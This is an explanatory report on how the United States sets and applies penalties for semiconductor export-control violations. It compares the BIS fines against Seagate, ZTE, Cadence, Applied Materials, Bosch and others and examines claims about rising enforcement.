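# The size of US penalties for semiconductor export-control violations

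## How the United States sets export-control fines

The United States restricts the sale abroad of advanced computer chips, the machines that make them and the software for designing them. A company needs a government licence to send such goods to certain countries or customers. If it ships without one, it risks a fine, the loss of its right to export or criminal prosecution. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives BIS its authority and caps the fines it can impose.

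### What the rules forbid

Making a chip involves firms in many countries. One firm designs it with software from another, a factory prints it onto silicon with machines from several suppliers, and another plant packages and tests it. BIS applies export controls at each of these stages. Some depend on the item and its destination country, others on the customer or how the customer will use the item.

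The newest controls took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand among the countries to which exporters now need a licence to send advanced computing chips, because buyers there might divert them. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, an exporter also needs a licence under the rule if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Before the rule, a data centre outside China could legally rent computing power to Chinese customers, because BIS had taken the view in 2009 that such a service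 fell outside the EAR.

The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes and individuals that the US government regards as a threat to its security or foreign policy. For most entries, nobody may send them anything subject to the EAR without a licence, including ordinary parts that would need no licence for another buyer in the same city. The requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from a third country and transfers inside the customer's own country. It currently applies only to parties named on the list. BIS (2025) had extended it to any firm that listed entities own by at least 50 percent, then suspended the extension for a year, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

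Goods made abroad can also fall under the EAR if they contain enough American content or are covered by the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to certain goods made abroad with specified US technology or software, or with equipment derived from US technology, when the goods are bound for particular countries or listed customers. Most advanced chip factories use American tools, so a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer may need a US licence even if it never enters the United States. BIS can fine a foreign company that ships such a chip without a required licence.

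### Civil and criminal cases

BIS brings civil cases itself, and in most of them it does not have to show that anyone meant to break the law. An honest mistake in classifying a product is enough for a case. BIS noted in a 2016 rule that it can therefore act in a much wider variety of circumstances than a prosecutor can. A few offences do require knowledge, such as servicing a machine that one knows was exported illegally.

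BIS's *Part 766*, the part of the EAR on enforcement, sets out the procedure. BIS sends the company a charging letter, and the company has 30 days to answer and to demand a hearing before an administrative law judge. BIS must then prove that its allegations are more likely true than not, but the rules of evidence used in ordinary courts don't apply. In export cases the judge only recommends a decision. The Under Secretary who heads BIS affirms, changes or vacates it, so BIS makes the final decision on its own charges before any review in court. Few companies seem keen to contest a charge, and many settle, often over a draft charging letter that BIS has not yet filed. A company that settles can neither appeal nor reopen the case.

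The Justice Department handles criminal cases. Prosecutors must prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted "willfully", which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. BIS can refer a case for prosecution and still impose its own penalty, but it cannot settle the criminal case.

### The civil maximum

ECRA caps the civil fine for each violation at a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and agencies normally raise such amounts every January for inflation. BIS's *Penalties* page gives $374,474 as the figure from 15 January 2025. The fixed sum was $364,992 the year before.

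The cap did not change in 2026 because the law ties the adjustment to the consumer price index for the previous October, and the government shutdown meant there was no index for October 2025. Vought (2026), the White House budget director, told agencies in April in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* that the statute allows no substitute calculation and that the 2025 amounts stay in force. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* includes export-control penalties among those frozen, and the Commerce Department's table in the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* still showed $374,474 on 6 August 2026. Congress could raise the cap, and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) mentions pending legislation that could make fines larger.

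The most BIS can fine a company for one violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Suppose a company without a licence sends one machine worth $10 million to a customer on the Entity List. BIS can fine it up to $20 million, twice the machine's value. Now suppose a second company, also without a licence, sends the same customer 100 parcels of spare parts, each worth $1,000. Twice the value of a parcel is only $2,000, so the fixed sum applies. If each parcel counts as one violation, the cap is 100 × $374,474, or $37,447,400, on goods worth $100,000 in total.

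The first company's maximum fine is twice the value of its shipments, while the second's is more than 374 times the value of its shipments. For transactions worth less than $187,237, which is half the fixed sum, the fixed sum applies to each one, so the total cap depends on the number of shipments. Above that threshold, the cap is twice the transaction value. If the first company had sent its $10 million of equipment in a hundred shipments of $100,000, its cap would also have been $37,447,400.

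### The criminal maximum

For each wilful violation, the *Penalties* section of ECRA in the U.S. Code allows a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A million dollars is not much to a large chip company, but fines for several violations can add up to more than that.

A general law on federal fines, 18 U.S.C. 3571(d), lets a court exceed ECRA's maximum and fine a defendant up to twice the gross gain anyone made from the crime, or twice the gross loss it caused to someone other than the defendant. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2024), this higher limit applies unless the law behind the conviction specifically exempts the offence. ECRA's penalty section contains no such exemption, so a company that gained $15 million from an illegal sale could be fined up to $30 million on a single count.

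A judge may not use the provision if working out the gain or loss would unduly complicate or prolong the sentencing. Since the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *Southern Union*, a jury must also find the amount beyond a reasonable doubt unless the defendant admits it, which makes the higher fine much easier to obtain in a plea agreement than at a contested trial.

A person convicted of violating an export control must also forfeit the property used in the crime, the gross proceeds and the exported items. The civil section of ECRA has no forfeiture provision, so in a purely civil case the fine is the only way to take back the profit.

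### How BIS arrives at a figure

BIS has wide discretion to set a civil penalty anywhere between zero and the maximum. Its guidelines for using that discretion in settlements are in Supplement No. 1 to Part 766. BIS (2024) revised them, effective 16 September 2024, with the stated purpose of tying penalties directly to the value of the transaction.

Before calculating a fine, officials decide whether the case calls for one. They can close the case without action or send a warning letter, and under the guidelines this is often appropriate for an isolated, good-faith mistake. If a case is too serious for a warning but is not egregious and did not seriously harm national security, they can settle it without a fine and impose conditions such as staff training.

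If a fine is appropriate, the director of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious. The director gives most weight to whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how much harm the export did or could have done to the aims of the controls. An export with a potential military use against US interests would count as significant harm. The director has to judge these factors without a points system, since the guidelines don't provide one.

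The other question is whether the company reported itself. A report counts as a voluntary self-disclosure only if the company makes it on its own initiative and it meets the formal requirements of the EAR. Together, the two answers determine the base penalty. The table shows the highest possible base penalty for each of the two invented companies.

| Type of case | Base penalty | One $10 million shipment | One hundred $1,000 shipments |
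|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the transaction value | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to the transaction value | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the statutory maximum | $10 million | $18,723,700 |
| Egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to the statutory maximum | $20 million | $37,447,400 |

A finding that a violation is egregious doubles the possible base penalty for the sender of the big machine. It multiplies the parcel sender's by 374, because the penalty is then based on the fixed sum per violation instead of the value of the goods. Self-disclosure halves the base penalty in either case, but that isn't enough to offset an egregious finding on small shipments.

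BIS then adjusts the base amount up or down. Wilfulness, managers' awareness and harm count again here as aggravating factors. So does deliberately not reporting a significant violation that the company has already discovered, so a company that stays silent forgoes the halving and may also face an increase. BIS gives credit for stopping the conduct and repairing the controls that failed, for exceptional cooperation, and for showing that it would probably have granted a licence had the company applied. A company's size, past record and compliance programme can raise or lower the penalty. BIS may also be more lenient with a company that is paying a large criminal penalty for the same conduct, and it warns in its guidelines that such combined settlements are a poor guide to later cases.

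None of these factors has a set percentage. The final fine can exceed the base amount but not the statutory maximum. An outsider who knows the facts of a case can work out which row of the table applies, but not how large the fine will be.

The guidelines also give companies a strong reason to settle early. A single export can involve several violations. In BIS's example, an exporter commits three by misclassifying a product, shipping it without the necessary licence and, as a result, making two false statements on the customs filing. If a case settles before BIS files the charging letter, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction. If talks fail, it reserves the right to charge them all. Charging all three could raise the maximum fine on a $10 million shipment from $20 million to $60 million, and the guidelines no longer limit what BIS may ask for.

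### Denial orders, suspended penalties and audits

BIS can also issue a denial order, which can take away a company's business. BIS describes the order as a ban on participating in any way in any transaction subject to the EAR. Other companies break the law if they join in an export transaction with the denied firm. A full denial order could be far more damaging than any fine within the cap for a chipmaker or equipment maker that depends on American parts and software. BIS can instead limit an order to particular goods, destinations or customers.

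BIS can impose an order denying export privileges as the penalty in a civil case. It can also issue a temporary order without hearing the company first, to prevent an imminent violation. A temporary order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it, for up to a year at a time if violations recur. After a criminal conviction under ECRA or certain related laws, BIS may deny export privileges for up to ten years.

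In settlements, BIS often suspends the denial order for a period of probation, and it takes effect only if the company breaks the terms. Those terms may include staff training and audits of the company's export controls by its own staff or an outside specialist. The largest recent case, against Applied Materials, combined audits and a suspended denial order with a fine at the statutory maximum, which Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* calls uncommon.

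BIS can also suspend all or part of the fine. It considers whether the company can afford to pay, and whether suspension would make the financial impact consistent with that of penalties on others for similar conduct. A company that keeps to the terms never pays the suspended part. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports one such case, a suspended penalty of $1.7 million for 18 violations involving about $400,088 of brushes. The Treasury therefore does not always receive the full announced fine, and any comparison of fines has to separate the amount announced from the amount paid.

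A general federal statute limits how many violations BIS can charge by giving the government five years from each violation to start proceedings for a civil fine. Congress extended the period to ten years for economic sanctions in 2024, but not for ECRA. The period stops running when BIS files the charging letter. In a long investigation, BIS may ask the company to sign a tolling agreement, which suspends the period. Signing can lower the penalty, and BIS does not hold a refusal against the company. Without an agreement, the oldest shipments in a long series gradually become too old to charge, and each one lowers the maximum fine by $374,474 or twice the shipment's value.

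## The Seagate record and the fines around it, 2017 to 2024

In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate, a California hard-drive maker, $300 million for selling to the Chinese technology company Huawei without a licence. *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) calls the fine the largest "standalone" administrative penalty in the agency's history. BIS had fined ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, much more, but ZTE had also pleaded guilty to crimes over the same conduct.

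### ZTE's two settlements

ZTE had built telecommunications networks in Iran with American equipment, in breach of the US embargo, and had shipped equipment to North Korea. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty in a Justice Department case and settled with BIS and the Treasury's sanctions office. BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018) puts the combined civil and criminal penalty at $1.19 billion. BIS's share was $661 million, then a record, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it.

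The deal lasted about a year. ZTE had assured BIS that it was disciplining the employees responsible, but had paid them bonuses instead. In April 2018 BIS activated the denial order, and in June ZTE agreed to a second settlement to have it lifted. BIS's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* sets the civil penalty at $1.761 billion. That total includes $361 million that ZTE had paid in 2017, so adding the headline figures for the two years counts that money twice. ZTE paid another $1 billion and put the remaining $400 million in escrow. BIS suspended that last part of the penalty and will waive it if the company keeps to the terms for ten years. ZTE also had to replace its board and senior managers and pay for a compliance team that BIS selected.

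Leaving out the suspended part, ZTE paid BIS $1.361 billion, about four and a half times Seagate's fine. As of June 2026, Seagate's fine was still the largest that BIS had imposed without an accompanying criminal case, according to Claims Journal's *Seagate Reaches $175M Settlement of Shareholder Claims It Concealed Sales to Huawei* (2026). Both ZTE settlements predate ECRA, which became law in August 2018.

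### The promise of higher penalties

In June 2022 Matthew Axelrod, then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, announced that BIS would punish serious violations more heavily, which it could do without a new law. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Announces New Policy Changes to Strengthen Its Existing Administrative Enforcement Program* lists the change under the heading "Imposition of Significantly Higher Penalties". Axelrod said in the speech (BIS, 2022) that officials would apply the existing guidelines "aggressively and uniformly", so that every case that deserved the label "egregious" received it. They would also use aggravating factors to raise fines as consistently as they already used mitigating factors to lower them.

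Axelrod argued partly from fairness, because a company that obeys the rules may lose sales to one that ignores them. He wanted the fine to remove that advantage. He also ended settlements in which a company neither admits nor denies the allegations. To get a reduced penalty, a company would have to admit the facts, so that others could learn from the case.

The policy was more lenient for lesser cases. BIS would begin offering settlements without a fine and would close minor self-disclosures within 60 days, because Axelrod wanted to concentrate a small staff on the worst violations. Ten months later he signed the order against Seagate, which had kept selling to a customer that its two competitors had given up.

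### What Seagate did

Seagate sold hard drives, not chips, but the case is still the benchmark for chip companies because Seagate broke the foreign direct product rule, which also covers chips made abroad with American tools. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Imposes $300M Fine Largest Penalty Ever Against Seagate* (2023) describes the case as one of BIS's first major enforcement actions under that rule. No later standalone fine has been larger, although Applied Materials' fine in 2026 came close.

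BIS had put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but foreign-made goods that fell outside the EAR could still reach the company without a licence. On 17 August 2020 BIS closed much of that gap. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, a foreign-made product now needed a licence if the seller knew that a listed Huawei company was a party to the transaction and if the factory that made the product, or a major component of that factory, was the direct product of certain US technology or software. A drive could therefore need a licence because of the equipment used to make it, even if it contained no American parts.

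Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba were the only companies in the world that could make hard drives. Western Digital and Toshiba stopped selling to Huawei. At a conference on 14 September 2020, one of them said it had stopped, while Seagate's finance chief said he saw no "particular restriction" on continuing. Within days Seagate was Huawei's only supplier of hard drives.

An internal message to Seagate's senior managers put revenue from Huawei's drive purchases at $600 million for 2020, up from less than $400 million the year before. In December 2020 the two companies signed a three-year agreement that gave Seagate priority over Huawei's other suppliers. Between January and September 2021 Seagate approved more than $1 billion in temporary credit for Huawei, including one line of $350 million that it approved within minutes. Seagate also cut an American customer's allocation so it could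 send more drives to China.

BIS held that the rule applied to Seagate's whole manufacturing process, while Seagate had read it as applying only to the last stage. BIS had written in its August 2020 notice announcing the rule that any specified equipment "involved in any of the production stages is considered essential", and therefore a major component of the factory. Seagate used a laser system of this kind to inspect its disks for pits, bumps and particles. It also used etching and deposition machines to make the parts that read and write data. Each type of machine was enough by itself to bring the drives under the rule.

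In an October 2022 securities filing, reported by Export Compliance Daily, Seagate said its drives were not subject to the EAR and that it believed it had complied with the law. It admitted the conduct in the settlement six months later. The BIS order describes Seagate's reading of the rules as an incorrect interpretation and does not allege a wilful violation. The mistake is harder to excuse after 27 January 2021, when one of Seagate's equipment suppliers warned the company in writing that drives made with the supplier's machines could need a licence. Seagate kept shipping until 29 September 2021.

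BIS counted 429 violations between August 2020 and September 2021, involving 7,420,496 drives worth $1,104,732,205. The violations ranged from a delivery of five drives worth $1,065 to much larger shipments, including one of 253,400 drives worth $38.7 million.

### What Seagate paid

The order lets Seagate pay the $300 million in twenty quarterly instalments of $15 million, from October 2023 to July 2028. By the end of October 2026, thirteen instalments totalling $195 million had fallen due.

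Seagate must also complete three audits of its compliance with the foreign direct product rule. An outside consultant was to conduct the first, covering 2021 to 2023, and Seagate's own staff were to conduct the other two, the last due in July 2027. BIS also imposed a suspended five-year denial order, which it can activate if Seagate misses a payment or an audit. Unlike ZTE's 2018 settlement, Seagate's does not list a new export violation as grounds for activating the order.

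The fine was about 27 percent of the transaction value, or roughly $40 per drive, at an average value of $149. The statutory maximum was about twice the transaction value, or $2.21 billion, and Seagate paid about 14 percent of that. The exact maximum is slightly higher because the fixed sum, then $353,534, applied to the smallest shipments. Adding the fixed sum for all 429 violations would raise the total by only $152 million, and Seagate's share would still be nearly 13 percent.

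The fine looks much heavier when measured against profit. BIS said it was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit on the illegal sales, which puts that estimate below $150 million. If that estimate is right, Seagate lost money on the sales after paying the fine, which matters for whether such a fine deters. But BIS did not publish the calculation, and an estimate of profit on the drives alone would leave out any lasting benefit from becoming a large customer's preferred supplier. BIS also did not explain how it arrived at $300 million when the maximum was more than seven times as high.

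Pension funds and other investors also sued, alleging that Seagate, its chief executive and its finance chief had inflated the share price by hiding the illegal sales and how much the company depended on them. They sued on behalf of everyone who bought the stock between 14 September 2020, the day of the finance chief's remark, and 19 April 2023, the day of the fine. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their first complaint in August 2024 but let part of an amended one proceed in May 2025.

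The two sides agreed to settle for $175 million in cash, and the defendants denied any wrongdoing, according to the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* that Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, one of the investors' law firms, filed in court on 29 May 2026. The firm's *In re Seagate Technology Holdings plc Securities Litigation* reports that the judge gave final approval after a hearing on 17 November 2026.

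The BIS fine and the settlement bring the cost of the Huawei sales to $475 million, or 43 percent of their value, before Seagate's own legal bills. The $175 million settlement compensates investors for allegedly misleading statements and is not an export penalty. A private company with no shareholders to sue it could make the same illegal sales without facing such a claim. The agreement also allows others to pay on the defendants' behalf, so Seagate may not bear the full amount.

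### GlobalFoundries

In November 2024 BIS settled a much smaller case, this one involving chips, with GlobalFoundries, a manufacturer based in New York State. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) describes 74 shipments of silicon wafers, the discs on which factories make chips, between February 2021 and October 2022. The 5,697 wafers, worth $17,101,679, went to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company that packages and tests chips. BIS had put SJ Semiconductor on the Entity List in December 2020 because of its ties to SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker. The fine was $500,000, according to MLex's *GlobalFoundries fined $500,000 by US export controls office* (2024).

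The violations began with a data-entry error. GlobalFoundries made the wafers for a Chinese customer that wanted them sent to SJ Semiconductor for packaging. Someone entered the customer's name in the "ship to" field of the order system, where SJ Semiconductor's name belonged. GlobalFoundries' software checked that field against the Entity List and found no match, although SJ Semiconductor's name was in the address field on every order.

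For a second customer, staff had filled in the form correctly. The software blocked those shipments as soon as BIS listed SJ Semiconductor, and they resumed only under a licence. For part of the period, GlobalFoundries was therefore sending wafers to SJ Semiconductor both legally and illegally. The company clearly knew about the listing, which counts against it, but the licence suggests that BIS might have approved the other shipments too if asked, which counts in its favour.

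GlobalFoundries reported the shipments itself, in April and November 2023. BIS said this disclosure and the company's "extensive cooperation" led to a "significant reduction" in the fine. The wafers were also among the least restricted goods under the EAR and needed a licence only because the buyer was on the Entity List.

GlobalFoundries' fine was 2.9 percent of the transaction value, compared with 27 percent for Seagate, and about 1 percent of the maximum. The fixed sum for 2024 applied to 51 of the 74 shipments, and the limits for all 74 add up to about $48.5 million. BIS also noted that every shipment had involved an inaccurate customs filing, but it did not charge those filings as separate violations. Doing so could have roughly doubled the maximum.

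Self-disclosure cannot explain the whole reduction. If BIS treated the case as not egregious under its 2024 guidelines, the base penalty could still have been as high as $8.55 million, and the fine was only about 6 percent of that. BIS must have started well below that maximum, given generous credit for other factors, or both. The charging letter includes no calculation that shows which.

The GlobalFoundries fine was small, but BIS rarely fines companies that disclose their own violations, as its officials have stressed in recent years. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke counts GlobalFoundries among the few companies BIS has fined after a voluntary self-disclosure, mostly in areas of high priority for national security.

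## Cadence, Applied Materials and the fines of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, promised a "dramatic increase in enforcement and fines for people who break the rules". Between then and June 2026 BIS settled at least six cases over chips or chipmaking. In two of them, it appears to have fined Cadence and Applied Materials as much as the law allowed.

### Cadence's sales to a military university

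Cadence Design Systems, based in San Jose, California, sells the software and hardware that engineers use to design chips. Its case concerned the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for building supercomputers with American parts. US officials believed those computers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university, which used the alias Central South CAD Center.

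Many of the people involved knew who the customer was, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff in both countries that sales to the university now needed a licence. Three months later the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees installed Cadence hardware on the university's campus. In 2019 one employee had a colleague recall a weekly email about customers and resend it without its reference to the Chinese army. Sales staff earned commissions on such deals, and some hid the real customer from Cadence's compliance department.

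Cadence's American lawyers noticed the connection around September 2020 and stopped the sales. Cadence then agreed to transfer Central South's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip company that shared personnel with Central South. Cadence asked Phytium to certify that it would not use the tools for military products, but some Cadence employees regarded Phytium and Central South as effectively the same customer. The transfers continued until February 2021, two months before BIS put Phytium on the Entity List too.

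Cadence pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy and admitted 61 civil violations. Of these, 56 were exports to Central South, which BIS's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) values at $45,305,317. Two were the transfers to Phytium. In the other three, Cadence's systems failed to block downloads by companies already on the Entity List.

Some lawyers doubt that the conviction is legally sound. Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues point out in *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities* that neither agency accused anyone at the American parent company of a wilful violation. A parent is not normally liable for what its subsidiary does. Prosecutors treated the Chinese subsidiary as Cadence's agent, but the plea agreement contains little evidence that the parent controlled the sales. Because Cadence pleaded guilty, no court tested the theory.

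### What Cadence paid

News reports and legal commentaries put the cost to Cadence at $118 million, $95 million or $140.6 million. All three figures are right but measure different things.

The plea agreement put the maximum criminal fine at about $90.6 million, twice the value of the exports. A 20 percent discount brought the fine down to $72.5 million. Cadence earned the discount by sharing its findings with investigators, agreeing to extend the time limit for charges, and improving its controls. It received only partial credit because it had not volunteered relevant messages, arranged interviews with certain employees in China, or reported the violations itself. Cadence also forfeited $45.3 million, the full value of the exports, which brought the criminal total to nearly $118 million. BIS's civil penalty was another $95.3 million, so the two agencies together imposed $213.1 million.

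Each agency then gave Cadence credit for money the company was paying to the other. BIS suspended half its penalty, $47.7 million, on condition that Cadence paid the criminal penalty. The Justice Department took $24.8 million off its fine. Cadence therefore had to pay $140.6 million in total. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the $24.8 million as credit for cooperation, but Cadence had already received the 20 percent discount for that. Duffy and colleagues link it to the BIS payments, which fits the Justice Department's account.

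The two credits add up to $72.5 million, the same as the criminal fine. Cadence therefore paid as much as it would have if the agencies had imposed only the civil penalty and the forfeiture. The prosecution still affected the total, since BIS could not have ordered the forfeiture in a civil case. It also left Cadence with a criminal record and three years of probation. In all, the company paid 3.1 times the value of its exports to the university.

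The civil penalty alone was 2.1 times that value. Duffy and colleagues conclude that the penalty was apparently the statutory maximum, though the exact cap depends on the value of each shipment and on the five other violations.

### Applied Materials and the detour through South Korea

Applied Materials, based in Santa Clara, California, makes chipmaking equipment. Its case involved ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a silicon wafer to change how it conducts electricity. The customer was SMIC, the large Chinese chipmaker connected to the GlobalFoundries case.

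In September 2020, according to Mondaq, BIS warned Applied Materials by letter that certain shipments to SMIC needed a licence because of the risk of military use. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Applied Materials shipped ion implanters to its subsidiary in South Korea, which assembled them and sent them on to China. BIS counted 56 actual or attempted re-exports, worth about $126 million. They began in November 2020, after the letter but before the listing, and continued until July 2022.

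The company's defence was that the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment, making it a Korean product. That test comes from customs law, where it helps decide a product's country of origin and tariff, but an American item stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. BIS regarded the machines as American ion implanters assembled in South Korea on their way to a listed customer, so each one needed a licence.

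In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million. The average violation involved about $2.25 million of equipment, far above the level at which the fixed sum applies, so the cap was twice the value of the goods. In its *News and Updates* announcement, BIS calls the fine the second-highest it has ever imposed, which is true only if one leaves out ZTE. David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, described it more precisely to Congress as the second-largest "stand-alone" penalty (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*).

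Seagate had also relied on its own mistaken reading of the rules, yet it paid only about 14 percent of its maximum fine. The letter is one plausible reason for the difference, since BIS itself had written to Applied Materials about this customer, while Seagate's warning came from a supplier. Chipmaking machines are also more sensitive than hard drives. Under the 2024 guidelines, a maximum fine suggests that BIS considered the case egregious and gave no net reduction for cooperation, even though the compliance staff and executives responsible had left the company. Applied Materials may still have gained by settling, because BIS could otherwise have charged several violations per shipment.

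### Smaller cases and Bosch

Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, settled in January 2026 for $1.5 million. The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte* dates the conduct to March 2021 through March 2022. The goods were already in China when Exyte's Shanghai affiliate caused their transfer to a listed SMIC company in Beijing. They were worth about $2.8 million, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

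Coastal PVA received the suspended $1.7 million penalty over $400,088 of brushes. Like GlobalFoundries' wafers, the brushes needed a licence only because of who bought them. The fine was more than four times the value of the sales, but Coastal pays none of it if it meets the terms. It must audit its export compliance within nine months and report any further violations it finds, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer*.

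Bosch, the German engineering group, broke the same foreign direct product rule as Seagate, also by supplying Huawei. From September 2020 to September 2024 it sent Huawei and its affiliates $72,369,361 worth of automotive software and tiny sensors of the kind used in phones and cars. Bosch reported the shipments itself and cooperated. In June 2026 BIS fined it $36,184,680, which is half the transaction value and the highest base penalty the guidelines allow for a self-disclosed case that is not egregious.

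Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that Bosch was the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy. Bosch agreed to give up its profits from the sales, but the department suspended part of that and collected about $3.6 million. BIS suspended about $3.6 million of its own fine in return, so Bosch's total bill stayed at about $36.2 million. Cadence, which had not disclosed its violations, paid more than three times the value of its sales and was convicted. Cadence's staff had also hidden a military customer, so disclosure was not the only difference between the two cases.

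BIS announced no further penalties between Bosch's settlement and mid-November 2026, but there may have been other small settlements, because it did not issue press releases about Exyte's or Coastal PVA's.

### The fines compared

BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists two less prominent cases. Integra Technologies received a $3.3 million penalty for 94 shipments of transistors and related parts that reached Russia through distributors. Alpha and Omega Semiconductor received a $4.25 million penalty for sending Huawei about 1,650 power chips and demonstration boards. The report does not give the value of those goods.

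In the table, "at most" marks percentages for cases where the exact cap is unclear. These percentages use the lowest cap the known facts allow, either twice the total value or the fixed sum for every violation.

| Date | Company | Transaction value | Civil penalty | Share of value | Share of cap | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Seagate | $1,104.7 million | $300 million | 27% | About 14% | None |
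| November 2024 | GlobalFoundries | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% | About 1% | None |
| December 2024 | Integra | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | 49% | At most 10% | $1.5 million |
| June 2025 | Alpha and Omega | Not stated | $4.25 million | Unknown | At most 76% | None |
| July 2025 | Cadence | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 210% | Apparently 100% | $47.7 million |
| January 2026 | Exyte | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% | At most 27% | None reported |
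| February 2026 | Applied Materials | $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% | 100% | None |
| 2026 | Coastal PVA | $0.4 million | $1.7 million | 425% | About 25% | $1.7 million |
| June 2026 | Bosch | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% | At most 25% | $3.6 million |

Seagate's fine is the largest in dollars, but among the eight cases with a known value it ranks seventh as a share of that value. Only GlobalFoundries' fine was a smaller share. Coastal PVA's fine was the largest share, mostly because of the fixed sum per violation, and the company may never pay any of it.

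Bosch and Seagate are the best cases to compare for judging whether BIS has become stricter, because they involved the same rule and the same customer. Bosch disclosed its own violations and paid 50 percent of their value. Seagate, which had said in a securities filing that it was obeying the law, paid 27 percent. The difference is fairly good evidence that BIS has become stricter, although Bosch's shipments went on for four years and Seagate's for 13 months.

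The rest of the evidence is weaker. The table has nine cases in a little over three years, and the jump to the statutory maximum comes from two of them, one of which included a criminal conviction. Exyte and Bosch paid about half the value of their sales. BIS had already set Integra's penalty at about that rate in December 2024, before the change of administration, though it suspended nearly half of the penalty. The guidelines that tie fines more closely to transaction value also date from 2024, so the new leadership may not be the only reason fines rose.

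### An eighteen-fold increase?

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic" and that the total had since risen "more than 18-fold" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The underlying figures are $16 million for 2024 and $324 million for 2025, a twenty-fold rise.

The comparison is with 2024 alone and does not hold for the Biden years as a whole. BIS fined Seagate $300 million in 2023, and eighteen times that fine would be $5.4 billion, far more than the known settlements. Annual averages don't support the claim either. Seagate's fine and the $10 million of civil penalties in 2024 come to $310 million, or at least $77 million a year over Biden's four years. The known civil penalties for 2025 and 2026 total about $400 million, or $200 million a year, which is less than three times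 as much. According to Newsroom America, an analysis by the think tank CSIS found that export-control fines were triple recent averages, a much smaller increase than Kessler claimed.

Even the comparison with 2024 depends on what BIS counts. Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution, which courts order after a prosecution, make up $216 million of the 2025 total, or two thirds. Civil penalties rose about eleven-fold, from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, and Cadence accounts for 88 percent of the 2025 civil penalties.

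BIS also appears to have counted Cadence's penalties without deducting the credits. The annual report lists the company's criminal fine as $78.5 million, probably a misprint for $72.5 million. Adding Cadence's forfeiture, which the list of convictions omits, to the report's totals for fiscal 2025 gives $324 million. Cadence accounts for $219 million of that but had to pay only $140.6 million. Counting only what it had to pay would reduce the increase to about fifteen-fold.

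Another $75 million came from a non-chip case, a fraud over helicopter parts sent to the Philippines. Without that case and the Cadence penalty, the 2025 total would be about $30 million, less than twice the 2024 total.

Kessler also said that civil penalties in 2026 had already reached double those of 2025. Known settlements total about $292 million for 2026 and $108 million for 2025, which is consistent with his claim, but Applied Materials alone accounts for 86 percent of the 2026 amount.

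## Whether the fines deter violations: the debate of 2025 and 2026

Two weeks after BIS announced its maximum fine against Applied Materials, David Peters, who heads export enforcement, told a House subcommittee that the fines allowed under ECRA were too low to deter violations. Other specialists worry that BIS is doing less to help companies follow the rules. Both arguments depend on how likely BIS is to catch a violation, which nobody knows.

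### The expected cost of an illegal sale

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way of thinking about this problem in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money compares the profit from an illegal sale with the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The fine deters the company only if the expected fine is larger than the profit.

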